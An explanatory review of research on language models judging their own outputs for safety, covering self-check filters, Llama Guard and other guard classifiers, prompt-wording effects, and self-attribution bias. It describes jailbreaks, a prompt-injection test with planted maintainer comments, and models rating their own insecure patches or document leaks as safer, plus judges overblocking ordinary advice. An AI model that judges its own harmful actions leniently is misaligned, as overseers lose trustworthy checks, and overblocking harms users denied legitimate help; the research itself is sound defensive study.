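NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports two tests. The first, from June 2023, used the simple prompt on 100 messages meant to provoke harmful replies and 100 ordinary requests for help. Three OpenAI models blocked between 70% and 80% of the hostile messages and allowed 97% to 100% of the ordinary ones. NVIDIA added Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in March 2024. It blocked 63% of the hostile messages and returned an error on another 36%. NVIDIA counted the errors separately because it is debatable whether an error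 counts as moderation.

The second test, from January 2024, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, given the complex prompt, with *Llama Guard* (2023), a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to classify requests and answers by type of risk. Both models read only the users' messages. NVIDIA publishes accuracy and detection rates, from which approximate false alarm rates can be calculated.

| Test set | Filter | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
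|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set (1,680 messages) | Self-check | 66% | 88% | about 45% |
| OpenAI moderation set (1,680 messages) | Llama Guard | 82% | 66% | about 11% |
| ToxicChat (10,165 messages) | Self-check | 67% | 85% | about 35% |
| ToxicChat (10,165 messages) | Llama Guard | 94% | 44% | under 2% |

(NVIDIA gives the number of harmful messages in the OpenAI set as 552, or 31.1%, and those two figures disagree. The false alarm rates barely change whichever is right.)

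The self-check blocked at least a third of the harmless messages. NVIDIA calls this "overly defensive" and says it will try other prompts. The rules about code and impersonation, rather than the model's judgment of harm, probably caused some of these blocks. The tested models are also old, and NVIDIA gives no comparable figures for newer ones on the same page, so a developer who turns on the self-check today knows little about how it will perform.

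### Self-check or separate classifier

NVIDIA has told developers that Llama Guard moderates content significantly better than the self-check method, and its accuracy in the table is higher. But only 7% of the ToxicChat messages are harmful, so a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 93%, one point below Llama Guard. The self-check caught nearly twice as many of the harmful messages but wrongly blocked about twenty times as many harmless ones. Most companies would choose Llama Guard given those results. We can't conclude from them that it is the better judge, because the two filters balance missing harm against blocking harmless messages so differently. A milder prompt might have brought the self-check's results closer to Llama Guard's, or GPT-3.5 might still have done worse at a low false alarm rate.

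Classifiers have advantages besides accuracy. A large model that checks its own traffic costs as much per word as the product it protects, while Llama Guard and its competitors have only a few billion weights. *SLM as Guardian* (2024) argues that training stricter behaviour into the large model instead raises training costs and can make the model less helpful. It proposes a small model that both detects harmful requests and writes the refusal. A classifier also stays the same when the company changes its main model, and it always replies in the format it was trained to use. NVIDIA currently advises using a purpose-built safety model, such as Llama Guard 3, if the main model does not reliably follow the judging prompt.

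A classifier need not add much delay. NVIDIA advertises about half a second of added waiting for five guardrails running in parallel, though that is a vendor's figure. Wang and colleagues measured delays of 0.26 to 0.51 seconds for the Llama Guard models and 0.03 to 0.08 seconds for their own small guard, but they ran the Llama Guard models before the writing model and their own guard alongside it. A developer could run Llama Guard alongside the writing model too.

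Their comparison of how much each guard catches is more informative because it tests several classifiers on the same attacks. Averaged over all attacks and protected models, the first Llama Guard let through 66% of the jailbreaks, Llama Guard 2 let through 41%, Llama Guard 3 let through 26%, and Wang and colleagues' intent-trained model let through 18%. The gap between these separate classifiers is much larger than the gap between GPT-4 guarding itself and the best small model guarding GPT-4, so the choice of classifier matters more than whether a separate classifier is used instead of self-judgment.

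*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gives reason to distrust the published scores of classifiers. Young tested ten guard models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, many of which framed harmful requests as business or research work. Young suspects that the guard models had seen public test prompts in training.

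The two percentages are not quite comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless by Young's totals, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. To reach 91.0% on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard must have flagged at least 85% of the harmful ones, even if it passed every harmless one. It flagged at most 36% of the harmful new prompts, so detection fell by at least 49 percentage points. It is less certain that prior exposure caused the fall, since Young wrote the new prompts to be subtle and they may just be harder. An IBM model, Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points.

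In Young's test, the Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught about three quarters in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts and settings, and a classifier that does well in one published test may well perform differently in another.

Two of the ten classifiers, Granite Guardian 3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model, sometimes wrote harmful content in reply to a prompt they were supposed to classify. These guards are fine-tuned language models, so they can revert to answering prompts. Young did not test a general chat model with a judging prompt on the same requests, so it is unclear whether a self-check would have handled requests disguised in business language better. Brown and colleagues found that Vicuna recognised its own harmful answers better than three commercial moderation services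 did, which suggests that a self-check might do better, but Vicuna was judging answers, and Young's classifiers saw only the requests.

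## How much does the verdict depend on how the question is put?

A developer who builds a self-check has to write a question for the judge, and small changes to that question can change the verdict. Phute and colleagues tried their yes-or-no question before the text in one version and after it in another:

| Judge | Writer | Detection, question first | Detection, question last | False alarms, question first | False alarms, question last |
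|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

The detection rate never changed by more than two percentage points, but Llama 2's false alarm rate changed a great deal. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged four out of five harmless answers from GPT-3.5, so its perfect detection rate on that model's harmful answers is little evidence that it can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

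Phute and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 becomes overcautious when it is primed to look for harm before it reads the text, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms whether the question came before or after the text, so the effect does not occur in every model.

### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

Half the texts in that experiment were harmful. Suppose instead that Llama 2 checks 10,000 of its own answers and that 1% of them, or 100, are harmful:

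| | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 96% of 100 = 96 | 98% of 100 = 98 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 42% of 9,900 = 4,158 | 9% of 9,900 = 891 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96 / (96 + 4,158) = 2.3% | 98 / (98 + 891) = 9.9% |

Moving the question to the end makes each flag about four times as likely to be correct, but nine out of ten flags are still wrong. On the balanced test set, about 92% of the same judge's flags would have been correct.

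If Llama 2 caught all 100 harmful answers with the question last, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 9.9% to 10.1%. For half its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. Even GPT-3.5's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 7%, in which case only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

### Better judgment or a higher threshold?

Moving the question could have made Llama 2 better at telling harmful text from harmless, or it could just have made it slower to say "harmful". Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals, and the same formulas work for verdicts:

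d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A higher d′ means the judge separates the two kinds of text better. A lower c means it labels text "harmful" more readily.

Llama 2 seems to have judged its own answers better when it read the text before the question. Its d′, which measures how well it separates harmful from harmless text, was 1.95 with the question first and 3.39 with it last. Its threshold, c, also moved, from −0.77 to −0.36. If only the threshold had moved, Llama 2 would have caught about 73% of the harmful answers at its new false alarm rate of 9%, whereas it caught 98%. These estimates are rough because they assume normal curves and rest on about 50 texts of each kind, but one more missed answer would still leave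 d′ at about 3.1.

Other changes to a prompt may affect only the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of clarity. Average d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, was 2.46 under prompts that put answering first and 2.25 under prompts that put evidence first. Most other differences in d′ were too small to be reliable. The threshold changed more, and all 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under those that put answering first. More explicit instructions also led to more refusals but did not reliably improve d′.

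Gupta and Tanwisuth tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but used only 28 to 30 requests for each frontier model. They measured whether the models refused, not how the models labelled text. If judging works the same way, a sternly worded question will catch more harm mainly by making models flag more text, harmful or not.

### Judging compared with answering

A model may also do worse at judging safety than at answering safely. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested this on 13 models with 1,442 harmful requests. The models answered the requests both directly and inside six kinds of jailbreak. In a multiple-choice test, they picked the better of two answers, one harmful and one a refusal. In a safety judgment test, they read a request with one answer and labelled that answer safe or unsafe.

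GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. An older OpenAI model wrote the harmful answers by continuing an opening sentence the researchers supplied, so the judges were mostly reading other models' text.

The failure rate is the share of harmful answers in the answering tests and the share of wrong verdicts in the judging tests. These are the results for six of the models, with averages for all 13 calculated from the published figures:

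| Model | Answering plain requests | Answering jailbreaks | Judging | Judging step by step | Judging after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 8% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 14% | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 24% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 12% | 27% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2% | 7% | 43% | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral (7B) | 3% | 47% | 40% | 41% | 17% |
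| Average of all 13 | 1% | 23% | 29% | 36% | 17% |

Mou and colleagues conclude that most models are worse at judging than at answering. All 13 were worse at judging when the requests were plain, but only seven were when the requests contained a jailbreak. The other six, including GPT-3.5, made fewer errors when judging than when answering.

The two failure rates also measure different things. A model that refused everything would fail 0% of the time at answering and 100% of the time at judging, because refusing to give a verdict counts as a wrong one. Mou and colleagues separated these refusals from real misjudgments in the multiple-choice test for five models. Refusals made up 14 of the 32 percentage points of error for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, but fewer than 4 of the 56 points for the 7-billion-weight version. The smaller model picked the harmful answer about half the time, as random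 guessing would.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict raised the error rate in safety judgments for 12 of the 13 models. Mou and colleagues suspect that the model writes harmful text while it reasons and that this text skews the verdict, but they did not test this. But in SelfDefend, GPT-3.5 judged requests much more strictly when it first had to summarise what the user wanted. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a short summary of a user's aim is a different task from open-ended reasoning about a harmful answer. Mou and colleagues' 2024 result may also not apply to the many current models trained to reason before they answer.

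Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the error rate for 10 of the 13 models and cut the average from 29% to 17%. Llama 3's error rate fell from 43% to 16%. A model that improves this much after three examples could probably already tell the texts apart but had trouble with the form of the question or the reply. Mou and colleagues required the verdict in a fixed data format, which may have contributed to the errors.

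### Twelve versions of one question

Newer models are also sensitive to phrasing. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, without adding jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer 12 times, each time with a different version of the judging prompt. All versions defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act. Some gave the judge the role of an expert, and some told it to check the answer claim by claim. Each combination came in three wordings.

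Sonnet called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version of the question. Sonnet was also one of the six writers, and it called 4.8% of its own answers harmful under one version and 21.9% under another, though the answers were identical.

Most of the variation came from the wording rather than from the expert role or the claim-by-claim instruction. With those two features held constant, changing the wording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. One of the three wordings was stricter than the other two in all four combinations of role and instruction. In the prompts that assigned a role, this wording described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another used "senior AI safety evaluator". It is hard to see why that difference should matter, and Zhang doesn't claim to know.

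The effect was far larger for some kinds of harm than others:

| Kind of request | Number of requests | Average share called harmful | Range across the 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Other illegal acts | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
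| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 0 points |

Weighted by the number of requests, copyright could account for up to 9.9 points of the overall variation, and the other six kinds together for at most 2.7. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful is a matter of opinion, so it makes sense that the prompt would sway the verdict.

The small ranges in the other categories are only weak evidence that the judge's verdicts are steady, because it called so few of these answers harmful. It called none of the harassment answers harmful under any version of the question, so we can't tell how steady it would be with a truly harassing answer. For chemical and biological requests, the range of 4.3 points is large relative to the average of 5.5%. Cybercrime is the best evidence of steady verdicts, with a range of 3.5 points around an average of 15%.

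Zhang had no human labels, so the strict versions may have raised false alarms or the lenient ones may have missed harm. The experiment also didn't measure how often Sonnet changes its verdict on an identical prompt. But Zhang used the least random setting, and the same wording was strictest in every combination, so chance probably doesn't explain the large differences.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) show in *JudgeSense* how to separate the effect of wording from chance. They gave 25 judges 880 items unrelated to safety, such as checking whether a statement was true. Each judge answered each item twice under each of two wordings, so they could subtract its disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. The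 loss was largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one question swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which inflated every judge's disagreement.

There is some evidence that wording matters less. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a training study, reworded its judge's safety-scoring prompt and found that the scores still correlated more than moderately. But scores can correlate well even if one wording makes the judge stricter about everything. In Zhang's experiment, the 12 versions ranked the six models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, but the rates themselves moved by up to 24 points.

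### Steady on violence, unsteady on advice

Verdicts also vary with the judge, the language of the text and what the judge has to look for. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested all three on answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to 356 requests. Of the requests, 300 asked for advice or decisions on matters such as credit, visas and hiring, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, judged each answer on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was safe, refused the request or gave enough warnings.

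The researchers then changed the answers while trying to keep the meaning. They translated every answer into five other languages with Google Translate, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten styles, such as more formal or with the conclusion at the end.

They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Raw percentages can mislead here. Two judges that each call 95% of texts safe at random will agree about 90% of the time. These are the alphas for the question of whether the answer was safe:

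| | Advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| One judge across six languages | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.80 |
| One judge across rewritten styles | 0.08 to 0.65 | not tested |
| Six judges compared in English | −0.04 | 0.60 |

On violence and crime, the judges mostly agreed with each other, and each was mostly consistent with itself. On advice, their raw agreement was 74%, but that was no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while most of the other judges passed most of it. The judges disagreed about what counts as harm, and rewording the question may not settle that.

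GPT-4o mini, judging its own answers, gave the same verdict to every piece of advice in all six languages, so its alpha cannot be calculated and it is useless as a filter, despite being perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent. It called one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out.

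GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violence requests or gave standard safety disclaimers, so the judges were largely agreeing that a refusal is safe. Their agreement is weak evidence of how consistently they would label a detailed harmful answer from a jailbroken model. The study also had no human labels.

In the older experiments, judges differ in the same way on jailbroken text. Mou and colleagues had four judges assess GPT-3.5's answers to one set of jailbreaks. Llama Guard rated 15% of the answers harmful, GPT-4 16% and Claude 3 30%, while GPT-3.5 rated 39% of its own answers harmful. All four judges still ranked the six models they assessed in the same order of safety.

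The style of an answer can mislead a judge even when it barely affects how people label the answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in several styles, and a human annotator's labels hardly changed. Rewriting the answers as stories raised three safety classifiers' miss rates on harmful answers by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. Bullet points made the classifiers slightly more accurate. Self-checks also did badly against a jailbreak that presents the request as fiction, and the story result suggests that style alone could cause some of those misses.

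Telling judges the consequences of their verdicts can also distort those verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Manan Gupta kept 1,520 answers unchanged but told the judges what their verdicts would mean for the future operation of the model that wrote the answers. This systematically changed the verdicts. A self-check prompt that tells the judge what will happen after a "yes" may therefore bias the result.

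### Changing the definition of harm

Rewording a definition can move a verdict a lot, but replacing the definition often moves it no further. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, both general models and specialised safety classifiers, mainly on users' requests. Removing the definition of "unsafe" from the prompt left their accuracy about the same. The paper then tested two altered definitions. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other treated even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. On requests in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

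Most of the judges could follow instructions that had nothing to do with harm, and correctly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. But under this rule, the Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, gave the wrong verdict on 15% to 45% of harmful requests unrelated to sport.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. So they could interpret the definitions, and the safety wording seems to have shifted their verdicts back towards the boundary they learned in training.

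This helps explain why Phute and colleagues' bare question worked without defining "harmful", since a model with safety training may not need a definition. It also means that a company can't count on a self-check to apply its policy just because the policy is in the prompt. If that policy differs from what the model learned in training, the model may keep applying what it learned, and a trivial change of wording may make it stricter or more lenient about everything.

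### Which verdicts survive rewording

A formula from Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, helps to show why clear cases should be steadier than doubtful ones. It describes the probability that a model picks one of two answers to a moral dilemma:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, θ can be read as the model's underlying leaning, m is how far the framing pushes the answer in one direction or the other, and s sets how decisive the model is. If the formula also applied to judgments of harm, with m and s both 1, a plainly harmful text with θ at 4 would have a 99% probability of being judged harmful under one framing and 95% under the other. For a doubtful text with θ at 0.5, the probabilities would be 82% and 38%. These numbers are invented and Huang studied moral dilemmas, but the copyright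 results look like the doubtful case.

Phute and colleagues' harmful answers were mostly explicit, and the judges caught at least 96% of them in both orders. The finding that a model will usually recognise its own blatantly harmful answer therefore holds when the order changes, which is the only change to the question that anyone has tested on such answers with reliable labels. Llama 2's false alarm rate did depend on the order, and in one order the model flagged even plainly harmless text. In the formula's terms, the question's position must have had a very large effect on Llama 2. GPT-3.5's false alarm rate showed no such dependence, but the test covered only 50 texts.

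The evidence is poor for answers between the two extremes. Jailbroken answers are often partial, wrapped in a story or mixed with disclaimers, and judges seem most likely to change their verdicts with the wording on answers like these. Zhang's 12 versions are the broadest test of a model judging its own answers, but without human labels we can't tell which of Sonnet's verdicts were right. Until someone repeats the test with other wordings, a claim such as "a self-check lowers attack success to 2%" holds only for the judge and prompt that produced it.

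## Is a model more lenient when the answer appears as its own?

A model is often more lenient toward text it has just written if it is asked to judge that text in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions in a fresh context and as their own earlier output. The models tended to give more lenient ratings when the actions appeared as their own. The tests mostly involved code and actions taken with software tools, such as sending an email, so it is unclear how strongly the bias affects verdicts on jailbroken chat answers.

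### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of the same action in a fresh context, in a later turn of the conversation, or within the reply that contains the action.

The later-turn and same-turn formats imply who wrote the text without saying so. The researchers also tried prompts that named the author. Separately, they varied whether the judge had actually produced the action or the researchers had supplied someone else's. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

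In one test, the models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In another, the researchers used prompt injection, which hides an instruction in material that the model reads while working. They planted comments in the program's files that posed as notes from its maintainers and called for unsafe code. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, then asked whether each patch should be approved.

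The planted-comment test most resembles a jailbreak, because something in the input leads the model to produce what it should have avoided, and the model then judges the result. In one setting, the judge was five times as likely to approve a patch produced this way when it appeared as the judge's own work. All these patches contained a security flaw, so every approval was a mistake. A fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company.

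In a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, so random variation can't explain the pattern. If a filter blocks anything above a set score, a drop from 9 to 0 lets through an action it would otherwise have blocked.

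*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports a smaller effect. Models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

The computer-use tests probably exaggerate the effect because Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. A model that disowns an action has presumably judged it to be bad, so the remaining cases lean towards leniency.

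### How much worse the ratings sort good from bad

Correctness has an outside standard because each patch either passes or fails the program's tests. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

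Suppose three working patches score 9, 8 and 7, and three broken ones score 5, 3 and 2. The working patch scores higher in all nine pairings, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge is more lenient toward the broken patches and gives them 8, 5 and 4, the working patches win seven pairings, tie one and lose one, and the AUROC falls to 7.5/9, or 0.83. If the judge instead added two points to every patch, the AUROC would stay at 1. Like d′ in the previous section, AUROC measures how well a judge tells the two groups apart, regardless of how strict the judge is overall.

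GPT-5 had written the patches in the comparison below:

| Where the patch appears | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 raised its ratings of its broken patches more than its ratings of the working ones, which is why the separation shrank. Based on these AUROCs, a cutoff that wrongly rejected 5% of working patches would catch roughly 95% of the broken ones in a fresh context, 63% in a later turn and 54% in the same turn. These estimates are rough because they assume normally distributed scores with equal variance, which ratings on a ten-point scale are not, but they suggest that a fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 would let many more broken patches through.

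The starting value of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that reads a patch without running it. In comments on the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias*, Gabriel Wu, a researcher who works on OpenAI's confession training, was puzzled that average scores hardly differed between the models that wrote the patches. Most judges scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. He wondered whether the problems were too easy or the judges not good enough, but he found the main result interesting either way.

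The paper also describes the same-turn test in two ways. In the methods section, the model writes and rates a patch in one reply, but in the limitations section, the patches come from a model that had not been asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues think this second setup may understate the bias, since the judge did not quite write the text it is rating.

### Naming the author and being the author

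Telling a judge "you wrote this" changed its ratings very little. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its source. Each judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when a patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply and the model had actually written it.

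The cross-model tests show that both conditions matter. Each model rated its own patches and the other models' patches in the same formats, and the leniency was concentrated on models' own patches. If the later-turn question were simply softer, judges would have been lenient towards all the patches. In a fresh context, models showed little leniency towards their own patches, according to a reply in the online discussion. This fits Phute and colleagues' experiment, in which judges caught their own harmful answers about as often as another model's.

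When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of its patches with different amounts of hidden reasoning, the bias neither shrank nor grew consistently. In some cases it weakened with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suggest this happened because the test removes the reasoning before the model gives its rating, so the conversation looks less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

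Supplied text gives a less tidy picture. In the computer-use scenarios, the researchers wrote the actions themselves, and ratings still shifted. With essays on ethical dilemmas, again supplied, the main text reports that models rated the same essay as less harmful when it appeared as their own. But the appendix ranks ten models by their average shift, and seven of them were harsher on an essay that appeared as theirs:

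| Model | Shift towards leniency, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.79 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −1.27 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | −2.42 |

On average, ratings shifted about half a point towards strictness. The main text may count individual ratings while the appendix averages them, but then a few large shifts would have to outweigh many small ones. These essays are closer to chat answers than code patches are, and they give no good evidence of leniency. When the models wrote the text themselves, here short stories about moral dilemmas posted on Reddit, the leniency again appeared mainly when the same model wrote and judged the text.

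A developer who tests a self-check on a stored collection of harmful answers could therefore miss the problem, because only answers the judge has just written trigger the bias. The judge might do well on the collection and then be too lenient with its own new answers. Khullar and colleagues' remedy is to copy the text into a new context, as Phute and colleagues' filter already did. Asking in a later turn is tempting because the system can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation instead of processing the text again.

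### Recognising and preferring one's own text

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, an earlier finding that models favour their own writing over other writing that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether this happens because models recognise what they wrote. They collected news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans, then showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which was better or which it had written.

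GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When shown a single summary and asked whether it was the author, GPT-4 was extremely reluctant to say yes, even when it was, while the other two models tended to say yes to any summary. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

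After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models trained on unrelated skills, such as counting vowels, followed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes preference but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

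Their test with labels seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that naming the author has little effect. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own, even when the labels were false. The effect did not clearly appear on the other set or with Llama 2. The two experiments differ in age and in task. A label can sway a choice between two summaries of similar quality, but a judge can find the flaw in an insecure patch regardless of its label.

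Another explanation needs no recognition at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in twenty it would be 20. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. The judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than human raters did, whether or not the pair contained the judge's own answer. So a model may favour its own answers simply because their wording is the most familiar to it.

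Perplexity only partly explains which answer a judge prefers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity differences, the judge still favoured an English answer more over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

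Favouritism is also hard to tell from good judgment, since a model may prefer its own answer because it is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's choices with those of three outside models, although outside models have biases of their own. It finds that the style of the answers and the judge's later training both affect the bias.

These studies have limited relevance to a self-check filter because they mostly have a judge pick the better of two harmless texts, while a filter has to decide whether a single text is harmful. A judge might like its own prose and still rate it harmful. Khullar and colleagues also held the text constant, so the judge's stylistic preference alone can't explain why the rating changed with the text's position.

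Familiarity could still play a part, because a text's perplexity depends on what comes before it. A jailbroken answer is quite predictable after the jailbreak that produced it, but may be surprising on its own, since a safety-trained model rarely writes such things unprompted. Another model's answer would be less predictable after the same jailbreak, which fits the finding that judges are lenient mainly toward their own output. This is a guess, and Khullar and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

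### Asking inside a jailbroken conversation

When a user asks about a jailbroken answer in the next message, the jailbreak is still in the input and may also make the verdict more lenient. The code experiments mainly address the effect of the answer appearing as the model's own.

An experiment in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the SelfDefend team), comes close to the jailbreak case. In their method, Checking as Context, a model answers a request, checks its answer, and then writes a new one with the original answer and the check still in its input. This cut attack success substantially for several kinds of jailbreak, in one case from 95% to 2%. A jailbreak can therefore stop working even while it remains in the conversation.

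That 2% describes the rewritten answers and is weak evidence about the verdicts. A model might call its first answer harmless and still refuse on the second attempt, perhaps because the request for a check makes it more cautious. A control in which the model answers again without a check would help separate these explanations.

The paper's mathematics does give the verdict a role. It replaces language with a simple numerical task in which the model sees earlier attempts and a score for each, but never the correct answer. The score for an attempt y on input x is

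r(x, y) = −‖Wx − y‖²

where Wx is the correct answer, so an attempt scores higher the closer it comes. The paper proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can have weights that let it use these scores to improve its next attempt. For two attempts, a single layer with two attention heads (components that pick out relevant parts of the input) is enough, and longer lists need more layers. Wrong scores act like wrong teaching, so correction should only be as good as the check. The proof shows that such weights exist, not that training produces them. In the team's experiments on social bias with Vicuna and Llama 2, though, more accurate self-checks did go with better final answers.

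There is also evidence that a model asked about its own conduct within the conversation may leave out information that its activations contain. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads the internal activations of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts. The other, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. The paper reports that the tool can reveal awareness of a jailbreak that the model "cannot verbalize". The result may not show awareness, though, because a concept such as "explosives" may only reflect the topic of the request, and the answering part could infer the rest.

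### Training a model to confess

Asking a model to judge its answer in the same conversation can work if developers train the model for it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to report its failings. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and policies the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer complied with each, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments.

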